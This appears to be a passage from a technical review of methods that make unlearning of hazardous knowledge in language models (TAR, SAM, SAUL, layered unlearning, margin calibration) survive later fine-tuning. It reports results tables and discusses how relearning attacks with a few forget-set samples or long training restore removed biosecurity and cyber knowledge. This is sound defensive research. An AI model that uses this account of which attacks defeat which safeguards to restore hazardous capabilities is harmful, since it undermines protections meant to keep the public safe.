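Sondej and colleagues tried MUDMAN on questions and answers about animal abuse and describe the result as a partial success. Masking helped somewhat, but meta-learning did not help at all, which they found puzzling. They suggest that cruelty may be a shallower feature of the model than the skills and knowledge in their other experiments.

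A chat model seldom displays cruelty it has learned, so an ordinary forget text may not activate the representations that unlearning should target. In RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues therefore first train a temporary adapter on the forget set to bring out the behaviour, compute the update with the adapter in place, and then discard the adapter. Without this step, RepSelect lost 14–66% of its effect on animal abuse, sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing their views) and facts about ten famous people. The step made no difference on WMDP, because the model already states the facts WMDP tests readily.

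Computing the common components from different data may address the problem more directly. In the main experiments, the researchers computed them on the forget set. In later tests, they used the retain set and weakened the strongest directions more sharply. This worked better on animal abuse, sycophancy and the famous people for all three models they tried, but made almost no difference on WMDP. These results would make sense if the forget set's common element was itself the target. Because cruelty is common in cruel replies but rare in kind ones, a filter built from kind replies is less likely to block the updates that remove it.

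RepSelect's reported gains should be read with the same caution as CIR's. Across five datasets and three models, it reduced the post-attack probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did. But every method had to stop at a strict limit on disruption, and most of the baselines barely unlearned anything within that limit.

For animal abuse, RepSelect had a modest absolute effect, reducing the average per-token probability of a harmful reply by about 13%, measured after the fine-tuning attack. In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning lowered this probability to 0.128, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.178, undoing most of the reduction. On biosecurity answers, the same attack raised the probability only from 0.017 to 0.033.

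Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions compound. If each token is 13% less likely, a particular reply of 50 tokens has only 0.1% of its former probability. But a tendency such as cruelty can appear in many different replies, and making one of them rare does not remove the tendency. A better measure would be how often the model writes something cruel after retraining.

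## The case for preparing the model against later fine-tuning

CIR and similar filters steer unlearning towards changes that later training is slow to reverse. A more direct approach puts the attacker into the objective. The developer simulates fine-tuning during unlearning and measures what the model knows after the simulated attack instead of before it:

minimise over θ: (largest value, over attacks a, of knowledge(a(θ))) + λ × retain loss(θ)

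In this min-max problem, the developer chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the knowledge left in a(θ), the weights after attack a, while the attacker chooses a to maximise it. "Knowledge" is any score that rises as the model gets better at hazardous questions. Suppose one unlearned model gives "1948", an answer it was meant to forget, a probability of 0.01, and another gives it 0.05. A short fine-tuning run raises these to 0.80 and 0.10 respectively. An ordinary forget loss favours the first model, but the min-max objective favours the second because it measures knowledge after the attack.

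Nobody can search every possible attack, so a practical method has to replace the maximum with something cheaper.

### Fine-tuning runs inside the training loop

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, replace it with an average over sampled fine-tuning runs. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), borrows from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights from which a little training makes a model good at a new task. TAR looks for starting weights from which training on hazardous material achieves little:

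1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, which need not resist fine-tuning.
2. Copy the current weights and run a sampled attack on the copy. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy and compute its gradient there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several attacks and average the gradients.
5. Add the gradient of a retain loss and apply the total to the original weights. This is the outer loop, and it then returns to step 2.

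Step 5 uses an approximate gradient. An exact gradient would account for how changing the starting weights changes the attack, but computing it requires differentiating through every fine-tuning step. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked copy unchanged. The retain loss combines cross-entropy on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's residual stream and that of the model from step 1.

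Tamirisa and colleagues use a tamper-resistance loss that maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, and with this loss the attack eventually failed at every step. They chose it after finding that the obvious option, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, taught the model to make the attacker's cross-entropy explode for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered quickly. An unbounded loss can encourage this because a huge value at a few steps can outweigh low values at all the others. But the same thing happened when they clamped the cross-entropy, so the lack of a bound can't be the whole explanation.

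### TAR against 26 attacks

They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks that varied the data, optimiser, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and batch size. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but a limited budget, such as 500 steps, because someone with a large share of the pretraining budget could train another model instead. The table shows accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and on average after them.

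| Method | Biosecurity, before | Biosecurity, after | Chemical, before | Chemical, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70.5% | 70.5% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 33.2% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 28.7% | 41.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

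When TAR first appeared in 2024, no other method came close to these results. Fine-tuning almost completely undid maximum-entropy unlearning done without simulated attacks, so TAR's advantage probably comes from the simulation and not from the entropy loss alone.

In the biosecurity run, preparing the model against later fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of about 30% of its margin over random guessing. RMU reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points.

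An average across attacks can also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one that works. If four of the 26 attacks had fully restored biosecurity accuracy and the other 22 had restored none of it, the average would have been 34.6%, almost exactly what TAR scored.

Later assessments were less favourable. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) states that none of several proposed defences, including TAR, had consistently withstood relearning. It cites tests that Che and colleagues published in 2024, but gives no figures for TAR. The claims for TAR also seem to have shrunk. An Aalto University seminar summary, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, says the safeguards survive thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas the conference paper's abstract says hundreds. In MUDMAN, removing masking weakened resistance far more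 than removing meta-learning did, so meta-learning was not the main source of that resistance.

### Training against the worst small change

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, doesn't simulate fine-tuning at all. It replaces the attack with the most damaging small change to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to the forget loss:

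minimise over θ: (largest value, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, of forget loss(θ + δ)) + λ × retain loss(θ)

where δ is a change to the weights and ρ is its maximum length. For small changes, the forget loss rises fastest along its own gradient g, so the worst change is approximately ρ × g/‖g‖. Each training step therefore computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient again at that point, and applies this second gradient to the original weights.

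Suppose the forget loss depends on one weight, w, and is low where the model no longer gives the answer. It has a steep valley near w = 0, where the loss is 50w², and a shallow one near w = 3, where it is 0.1 + 0.5(w − 3)². The steep valley has the lower minimum, 0 compared with 0.1, but an attacker who can move w by 0.3 from the minimum raises the loss to 4.5 in the steep valley and only to 0.145 in the shallow one.

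Suppose training starts at w = 0.1 with a step size of 0.005. The gradient there is 10, so ordinary training moves to 0.05 and continues towards the floor. With ρ = 0.3, SAM uses the gradient at w = 0.4, which is 40, and moves to −0.1. It then uses the gradient at −0.4 and moves back to 0.1, and it keeps alternating between these two points. Near the floor of the shallow valley, SAM moves w by only about 0.0015 per step. SAM can therefore settle in flat regions but not in steep ones.

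### How much a few texts restore

To see how easily unlearned knowledge returned, Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity material from Zephyr 7B, then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set. The next table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions, on which the original model scored about 64%. The last column shows accuracy after three epochs on 20 samples.

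| Method | Unlearned | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random weight noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

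After unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO) alone, fine-tuning on sixty samples restored nearly all of the removed knowledge. Adding a method meant to flatten the loss made the knowledge harder to relearn. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) helped most, but other methods also helped, such as averaging the loss over random changes to the weights or penalising the size of its gradient.

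But SAM mostly delayed the recovery. The attacker reached 43% accuracy with 20 samples after plain NPO, and needed between 20 and 40 to do so after NPO with SAM. SAM resisted repeated training on the same samples much better than training on a larger set. Three epochs on 20 samples brought accuracy to 41%, while one epoch on 60 brought it to 55%. MMLU accuracy was 42% with SAM and 44% without it, so most of the damage to general knowledge came from NPO itself.

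It is hard to say why SAM works, because it trains against weight changes of size ρ, which is much smaller than an attacker's first step. The experiments used ρ = 0.01, because 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. At the start of fine-tuning, AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7 billion weights, a single step covers a distance of about 0.84, or 84 times ρ. Any protection must therefore come from flatness that happens to extend well beyond ρ. The paper's plots show a flatter loss around the SAM model, but along random directions, whereas an attacker moves in a direction chosen to restore the knowledge.

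### A longer attack

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested SAM against Deeb and Roger's much heavier attack, which ran for 100 epochs on WMDP and 30 on the Years dataset. The paper calls SAM's benefit inconsistent. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after retraining.

| Method | Biosecurity | With SAM | Cybersecurity | With SAM | Years | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
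| Gradient ascent | 69.0% | 62.4% | 57.0% | 57.7% | 64.0% | 63.7% |
| NPO | 66.7% | 61.9% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| RMU | 49.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| MLP breaking | 58.8% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 47.4% | 51.5% | 47.4% |
| RMU with CIR | 47.6% | 33.0% | 50.5% | 49.2% | 37.4% | 36.6% |

SAM made almost no difference to NPO, the method with which it had looked best, on two of the three datasets. A likely reason is the length of the attack, since a defence that slows relearning over one epoch may make no difference after 100. SAM's largest gain, for RMU with CIR on biosecurity, came with a fall in MMLU accuracy from 63.7% to 57.2%. MLP breaking seems to benefit from SAM more reliably, but the paper reports identical figures for that combination on cybersecurity and Years across all five measures, so one set is probably a copying error.

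### Stopping when the model has forgotten enough

Some of the cost to general ability may come from unlearning that continues after it has done its job. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, address this by turning the forgetting into a constraint:

minimise retain loss, subject to cross-entropy on the forget set ≥ α

The threshold α defines how much forgetting is enough. Training enforces it through a weight λ on the forget set, which it updates at every step:

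new λ = max(0, λ + μ × (α − forget-set cross-entropy))

With α = 10 and μ = 0.1, a cross-entropy of 4 raises λ by 0.6 per step. At a cross-entropy of 12, λ falls by 0.2 per step until it reaches zero, and training then uses only the retain set. If the cross-entropy later drops below 10, λ rises and forgetting resumes. PDU instead constrains the retain loss and keeps optimizing the forget objective.

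SAUL also measures each loss after a small, worst-case change to the weights. The retain loss uses the change that raises it most, and the forget loss uses the change that best restores the forgotten answers.

Every method Choi and colleagues compared brought Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP close to random guessing. SAUL kept 54.2% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for Fan and colleagues' method and 58.1% before unlearning. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, retained knowledge fell from 66.9 to 48.3 with SAUL and to 39.0 with Fan and colleagues' method.

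The constraint seems to matter more than the sharpness-aware forget loss. After unlearning 1% of TOFU, SAUL scored 72.8 on a combined measure of retained knowledge. Removing the sharpness-aware loss lowered this to 66.0, and removing the constraint lowered it to 57.3. Removing both gave 61.2, so without the constraint, the sharpness-aware loss reduced the score. BLUR, a method that uses no sharpness-aware training, also kept 54.0% on MMLU.

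SAUL did not always score highest. When the task was to forget 10% of TOFU, it scored 76.9, while a rival sharpness-based method given the same constraint scored 82.0. More importantly, Choi and colleagues ran no relearning attack and state that they offer no guarantee against one. Their results show that sharpness-aware unlearning can be done without ruining the model, but not whether the knowledge stays forgotten when the method needs less compute.

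### Suppressing the data in stages

Qian and colleagues start from a guess about why relearning spreads. Unlearning, they suggest, adds a single inhibitor that suppresses all the hazardous facts together, and retraining on some of the facts switches it off for the rest. Layered Unlearning tries to create several inhibitors instead. With the forget set split at random into parts A, B and C, it has three stages:

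1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C while keeping the retain set.

The first stage can't use a general inhibitor, because that would also suppress B and C. If it creates an inhibitor specific to A, later retraining the model on B will switch off the inhibitors that cover B but leave A suppressed. Retraining on A, however, may switch off every inhibitor that covers A, including those that also cover B and C.

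This one-way barrier appeared in a toy classification task. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A restored accuracy on B almost completely in both cases.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr 7B on WMDP. They retrained the model on one part of WMDP, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text, and tested it on another part.

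| Retrained on, tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B, A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C, B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A, B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A, C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B, C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |
| Average | 42.5% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 46.5% |

When the attacker had only C and questions to train on, the barrier kept accuracy on A near guessing level. It failed in the other direction, where layering made recovery slightly worse. With ordinary text, the average advantage almost vanished.

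Layering helped SimNPO more. The average over the same six cases fell from 50.8% to 41.8% when the researchers retrained on questions, and from 50.5% to 41.7% when they retrained on text, though 42% is still far above guessing. The protection also worked in both directions.

In these tests the attacker gets whole parts, which favours the defence. Someone who collects hazardous facts independently won't know how the developer divided them. With three equal parts, the chance that ten random facts include none from A is about 2%, so a real attacker would almost always have some of the material that opens the barrier from the weak side. More parts wouldn't obviously help, because the model must learn to tell every pair apart, and the number of pairs rises from three with three parts to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues also report that each stage needs careful tuning, and they did not test fine-tuning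 on unrelated data.

### Attacks nobody simulated

The main objection to this approach is that a defence trained against particular attacks may stop only those attacks. The attacker acts after the defence is fixed, can try many learning rates and datasets, and can use whichever work.

Many of the 26 attacks used to test TAR were absent from its training, which is evidence that its resistance generalises. But the test was not fully independent, because Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR and then improved the method until it resisted them. This is sensible engineering, but it also shows that new attacks kept succeeding until the developers knew about them.

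SAM is a better answer in principle, because it assumes nothing about the attacker's data or optimiser. Fan and colleagues found that it also reduced recovery when they fine-tuned on 60 examples of news, school maths or film reviews, none of which resembled the forget set. It also preserved the unlearning against adversarial prompts. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a similar min-max defence against such prompts, which perturbs activations instead of weights. SAM's protection therefore works across several kinds of data, but it seems to hold only against short attacks, and an attacker who has the weights has no reason to stop early.

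The objection largely stands for published weights. It is weaker for a company that sells fine-tuning and keeps the weights private, because that company chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the maximum number of steps. Only the customer's data are unknown, and a developer could simulate a fair range of those. TAR looks more promising in this setting than for the published weights it was designed for, if it can be made to reduce general ability less.

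## Whether the shape of the loss decides how much returns

Filters such as CIR and defences such as TAR work with almost any forget loss, so their supporters can treat the choice of loss as secondary. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, see it as the main problem. They agree that gradient ascent, which keeps lowering the correct answer's probability without limit, ruins the model. But they argue that a loss whose gradient fades stops too soon, while the correct answer is still almost as probable as the top answer, and that a little fine-tuning then makes it the top answer again.

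If they are right, the property that keeps training stable also makes the knowledge easy to relearn. Otherwise, a developer can choose whichever loss does the least damage and try to make the unlearning last by other means, such as choosing which weights the training changes.

### How close the answer stays

Their argument uses the answer margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor.

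In the World Health Organization example, suppose two unlearned models both give "1949" a logit of 3 and "1945" a logit of 2, but the first gives "1948" a logit of 2.5 and the second gives it −1. Both answer "1949", but the probability of "1948" is 0.31 in the first model and 0.013 in the second, and the margins are −0.5 and −4. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "1948" by 1 in both models, the first answers correctly again and the second is still wrong.

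Yin and colleagues measure the margin at the position in each answer where the model is least certain, then average these margins over the forget set. They don't average over the whole answer because most of its tokens are ordinary words that any model would predict, and these would dominate the result. They then compare the average with that of a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. If the unlearned model's margin is higher, it is closer to giving the forgotten answers than a model that never learned them.

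They measured this for 14 methods and three sizes of Llama 3, after unlearning 10% of TOFU. The margin was higher than the reference's in 41 of the 42 models, a pattern they call the margin cliff. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model unlearned with gradient difference, whose general ability had collapsed. The 1-billion-parameter models had margins between −2.33 and −0.14, while the reference's was −4.01. A margin of −0.14 means the leading competitor is only 1.15 times as likely as the correct token, compared with 55 times at −4.01.

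### Why training might stop there

Training settles where the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss cancel out. The two losses conflict because forgotten and retained texts share wording. In this TOFU task, about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the text to forget also occur in the text to keep. Making a forgotten answer less likely therefore makes some retained text less likely too, which the retain loss counteracts. Under a fading loss, the forget gradient shrinks as the answer's probability falls but the opposing retain gradient remains, so the two balance early.

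The rest of the argument is arithmetic. If the correct token has probability p, its strongest competitor can have at most 1 − p, so

margin ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

If the retain loss holds p at 0.1, for example, the margin can't fall below −2.2. More generally, the theorem shows that if the retain loss keeps the average of log(p / (1 − p)) above the reference's margin, the unlearned model's margin must also exceed the reference's.

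Yin and colleagues derive the fading push for NPO, its variants and JensUn, and include SimNPO on similar grounds. For gradient difference, RMU and PDU, the push stays limited in size but doesn't fade. UNDIAL's push fades when the model matches its target distribution, which still gives the correct token some probability. For these four methods, they assume that the retain loss sets a floor. For the fading losses, the derivation makes a floor plausible but doesn't give its height, so that is also an assumption of the theorem.

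They then checked the floor directly and found that the average was above the reference's margin in 34 of the 42 models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already measured the margins themselves, and we can't tell from a high margin what caused it. The measurements also raise a problem for the theory. In the smallest model, gradient difference and RMU, whose push doesn't fade, stopped at −2.33 and −1.22, in the same range as the losses whose push does fade. Something other than a fading push must therefore be able to keep the answer close.

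The pattern is weaker outside TOFU. On MUSE's news articles, 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the reference's margin.

### Pushing until the margin is low enough

Their remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a loss that depends on the margin instead of the probability. For each token it is

loss = (1/κ) × log(1 + e^(κ × (m − m_ref)))

where m is the current margin, m_ref is the reference model's margin on the same token, and κ is 5. The margin is the gap between two logits, so the push on the correct token's logit is σ(κ × (m − m_ref)). With a reference margin of −4, the push is almost exactly 1 at a margin of −0.5 and still 0.92 at −3.5. It drops to 0.5 at −4 and to 0.007 at −5. In the World Health Organization example, minimising p would give a push of only 0.02 at a margin of −3.5.

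Margin Calibration is therefore a bounded loss whose gradient also fades, but unlike NPO's, it fades only once the margin reaches a chosen level. At least in theory, this makes the choice between stability and durability less stark than it first appears.

A developer applies it for 80 extra training steps on an already unlearned model, training only adapters and keeping the original method's loss. A second term penalises drift from the reference model on ordinary instructions.

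A weakness of the formula is that it also pushes down ordinary words in the forgotten answers. When the unlearned model and the reference predict a token equally well, the difference between their margins is zero, but the push is still 0.5. Yin and colleagues tried to protect these words by multiplying the push by one minus the reference's probability for the token. For NPO, this raised general usefulness from 0.21 to 0.29 and made relearning only slightly easier. For gradient difference and SimNPO, it lowered usefulness further, so pushing down ordinary words can't explain all the damage.

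### Fourteen methods and twenty samples

To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on 20 of the 400 questions in the forget set and tested it on others from that set. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. After this attack, the 14 models of the smallest size scored 0.41 on average, or 0.18 if they had undergone Margin Calibration beforehand. General usefulness was also lower with Margin Calibration, at 0.11 compared with 0.27 without it, when the same evaluator scored both versions. The main results table shows a larger drop, from 0.44, because its scores for the models without Margin Calibration come from a different evaluator.

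The next table covers six of the methods. The forgetting score averages four measures of how much of the original answers remains, so lower is better. The other columns give ROUGE-L after fine-tuning on 1, 20 or 100 forgotten questions. "MC" stands for Margin Calibration.

| Method | Margin | Forgetting score before attack | 1 question | 20 questions | 100 questions | MC, 20 questions | MC, 100 questions |
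|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | −2.03 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| RMU | −1.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| PDU | −1.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| UNDIAL | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

JensUn, SimNPO and UNDIAL had removed little knowledge of the authors before the attack, so their later scores are weak evidence about relearning. SimNPO also did poorly in a comparison by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, in which a language model rated how much a 3-billion-parameter Llama still revealed after unlearning 1% of TOFU. SimNPO scored 1.83 out of 2. The clearest return was with PDU, which had suppressed almost everything and whose score tripled between 1 and 20 questions. But PDU had also reduced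 the model's general usefulness to zero, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to write sentences again.

ROUGE-L can't separate those two things. If the correct answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", a model that gives a different name in the same sentence still matches five of the seven words. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris". "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while "Paris is the capital of France" scores only 0.5. The most useful baseline would be the reference model's score after the same attack, which Yin and colleagues leave out of their tables. If a model that never saw the authors scored 0.35, most of the attacked models would have recovered very little.

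At least some of the recovery is real. After the attack, the model unlearned with gradient difference gave Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name in full. When the same model was unlearned with Margin Calibration instead, it produced only strings of question marks before the attack and a fluent sentence afterwards, saying the name was "not provided".

The advantage shrinks as the attacker gets more data. With 100 questions, the average over all 14 methods is about 0.42 without Margin Calibration and 0.27 with it. For RMU, the protection ends abruptly, as ROUGE-L rises from 0.03 after 50 questions to 0.32 after 100.

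Yin and colleagues also report that the margin predicts recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the smallest models. But they calculated this across models from both before and after Margin Calibration, so it mainly reflects the difference between those two groups. Among the 14 original models, their published figures give a correlation of about 0.60. Five of the 14 are NPO and its close variants, which have nearly identical margins and scores. If those five count as one method, the correlation drops to about 0.2. UNDIAL has the highest margin but one of the lower scores after the attack. The margin may still matter, but this test is weak evidence that it explains the differences between existing losses.

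They also prove an upper limit on how far an attack can raise the margin, but it is too loose to guarantee anything in practice. For NPO with Margin Calibration, the limit allows a rise of 335, while the measured rise was 7.2. That rise is larger than the 4.0 by which Margin Calibration had lowered the margin below the reference, though the two figures come from different samples of questions. The attack therefore seems to have raised the margin back above the reference, so the remaining protection can't come from staying below it.

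### JensUn in two tests

Unlearning with JensUn looks fragile in that table but almost irreversible in its developers' experiments. Singh and colleagues used 100 little-known facts about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, which the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had learned in pretraining. After unlearning for 200 or 400 steps, they fine-tuned the model for 600 steps, either on 200 general-knowledge questions or on the 400 questions of the retain set. The table below gives accuracy on the forgotten facts, which was 76% before unlearning.

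| Method | 200 steps: unlearned | After general facts | After retain set | 400 steps: unlearned | After general facts | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusal, KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51% | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The contrast with gradient difference is informative because neither fine-tuning set contains the forgotten answers. JensUn with 400 steps resisted relearning from both sets, but with the default 200 steps, fine-tuning on the retain set reversed much of the unlearning.

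Singh and colleagues also gave the attacker part of the forget set, a setup closer to Yin and colleagues' attack. Fine-tuning on two of the five topics restored 3 of the 60 answers about the other three topics after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. Within the Salem topic, fine-tuning on 10 of the 20 questions restored only one of the other 10.

Different starting points probably explain most of the conflict. Singh and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and retain weight for each method, trained on five paraphrases of every question, and began their attacks from a model that got almost nothing right. The JensUn model in the 14-method test still had an extraction strength of 0.68 before any attack. Since JensUn doesn't train on the words of the real answer, a model trained with it can refuse reliably and still score badly on extraction strength.

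The scoring also differs. Singh and colleagues test each fact with many paraphrases, which is stricter than asking a single question, and their judge, a language model, gives no credit for a wrong name in a familiar sentence. The origin of the facts should have had the opposite effect, since knowledge added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, is usually easier to remove.

JensUn's results also conflict with Yin and colleagues' claim that longer training can't help with a fading loss, because training stays where the push and the pull balance. JensUn's push fades, yet doubling its training cut retain-set recovery from 23% to 3%. The model may not have reached the balance point after 200 steps. In that case the result doesn't refute the theory, but the theory has little bearing on training runs of ordinary length.

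A variant of Margin Calibration raises the same doubt. Developers rarely have a reference model for knowledge learned in pretraining, so this variant uses the original model's margins as its target. Yin and colleagues note that the unlearned model's margins are already below that target, so the margin term has little effect. They attribute the remaining effect on the forgotten answers to the original method's loss. Average ROUGE-L after the attack was only 0.20, close to the main version's 0.18, while general usefulness fell to 0.07. If the original loss can have this much effect in 80 more steps, it wasn't firmly stuck.

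### Changing the loss and little else

A fair test of the theory would change only the loss. Singh and colleagues come close to this with their two refusal methods, which both train the model towards the words "No idea", one using KL divergence and the other Jensen-Shannon divergence. Under both, the gradient on the correct token shrinks as the token's probability falls. But fine-tuning on general facts brought accuracy to 40% for one and 3% for the other. The shrinking gradient can't explain this difference, since both losses have it. The choice of divergence may not explain all of it either, because the learning rates also differed.

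The MUDMAN experiments compared losses after tuning each method by automated search, using hundreds of trials that all ended in the same relearning attack. Sondej and colleagues found reversed cross-entropy best when they scored methods by the loss on Python code or biology texts after relearning. Maximising entropy worked best when they scored by accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, so neither type of loss was consistently better. The first result is partly built into the scoring, because reversed cross-entropy raises the same loss that was used as the score. Its gradient persists when the correct token's probability is low, while the gradient from maximising entropy fades.

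However, MUDMAN's normalization step keeps the total size of the unlearning update from shrinking, whichever loss the developer uses. Its success against relearning is better evidence that keeping updates large helps than the comparison between the two losses is, and it suggests that a developer can do this without designing a new loss.

Sondej and Yang compared losses on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Llama 3.1 8B. They applied each loss to five groups of layers, without a retain loss, and stopped when general loss had risen by 0.5%. The table shows accuracy after the fine-tuning attack.

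| Layers | Circuit-breaker loss | Circuit-breaker loss with CIR | MLP-breaking loss with CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| 6–12 | 57.2% | 43.7% | 37.4% |
| 12–18 | 57.3% | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| 18–24 | 56.5% | 52.9% | 48.2% |
| 24–30 | 57.0% | 51.4% | 41.0% |

In layers 6 to 12, filtering the updates lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and changing the loss lowered it by another 6.3. Averaged over all five groups, however, the two effects were about equal, at 6.4 points for the filter and 6.6 for the loss.

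The experiment did not test the MLP-breaking loss without the filter. In a similar run in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, that loss alone did hardly better than circuit breakers, so the choice of loss seems to matter much more once a filter is in place. In the same paper, the benefit also depended on the data. With CIR in both cases, the MLP-breaking loss beat RMU by 18 points on biosecurity but was 2 points worse on historical dates.

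These losses act on activations, and they differ more in what they disrupt than in how their gradients shrink. Results from these losses are good evidence that the choice of loss affects relearning, but they don't test the margin theory.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues provide a small test of whether it matters that the push fades, since BLADE's switches off and PDU's persists. They fine-tuned models of 1 and 3 billion parameters for one epoch on TOFU's forget set, and unlearning weakened with both methods. Because the attacker trained on the answers, this shows only that a persistent push didn't prevent the model from relearning them.

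### Which weights the training changes

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, offer a rival explanation in which the loss matters only through the weights it changes. Their forget–retain alignment gap scores an unlearned model without attacking it. They first rate each weight's importance for the two kinds of text:

forget importance = |weight| × (activity of its input on forget texts / activity on retain texts)

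retain importance = |weight| × (activity of its input on retain texts / activity on forget texts)

The gap is then the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, minus the same similarity for the retain importances. For example, two weights may both have size 1, with the input to the first four times as active on forget texts and the input to the second four times as active on retain texts. Changing only the first weight then gives a gap of 0.94, while changing both equally gives zero.

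The score relies on the gradient for a weight being proportional to the activity of its input. Fine-tuning on harmless text can therefore hardly change a weight whose input is inactive on such text, so an unlearning change to such a weight should survive. The protection weakens when the attacker also trains on forgotten material, because that material makes the inputs active again.

Chen and colleagues tested this on TOFU with 30 unlearned models, leaving out any that had collapsed. The rank correlation between the gap and the amount of knowledge relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Without the models made by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Where the changes fall therefore seems to matter much more than their size.

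The score is less useful for choosing between ordinary losses, as they acknowledge. NPO, gradient difference and RMU all spread small changes over the whole network and have gaps below 0.01. RMU has the highest gap of the three at both model sizes, which should mean it relearns the least, but on average it relearned the most.

Their relearning results are more directly relevant to the dispute about fading. The table shows extraction strength, averaged over TOFU's three tasks, before and after fine-tuning on a mix of forgotten and retained questions.

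| Method | 1B, before | 1B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The first row is a control that the 14-method test lacked. A model that never saw the authors gained almost nothing from the same attack, so most of the recovery in the other rows must come from knowledge left in the weights. At 1 billion parameters, the three trained methods started from nearly the same level. NPO, whose push fades, then recovered less than gradient difference and far less than RMU, both of which have pushes that persist. If a fading push were the main cause of relearning, NPO should have recovered the most.

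Forget-retain pruning, the developers' own method, uses no forget loss. It sets to zero the weights that matter most for forget texts and least for retain texts. At 1 billion parameters, less knowledge returned after the attack than with NPO, at about the same general usefulness, and this difference is hard to explain by the shape of a loss. At 3 billion, the pruned model was less useful than the NPO model before the attack, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.66.

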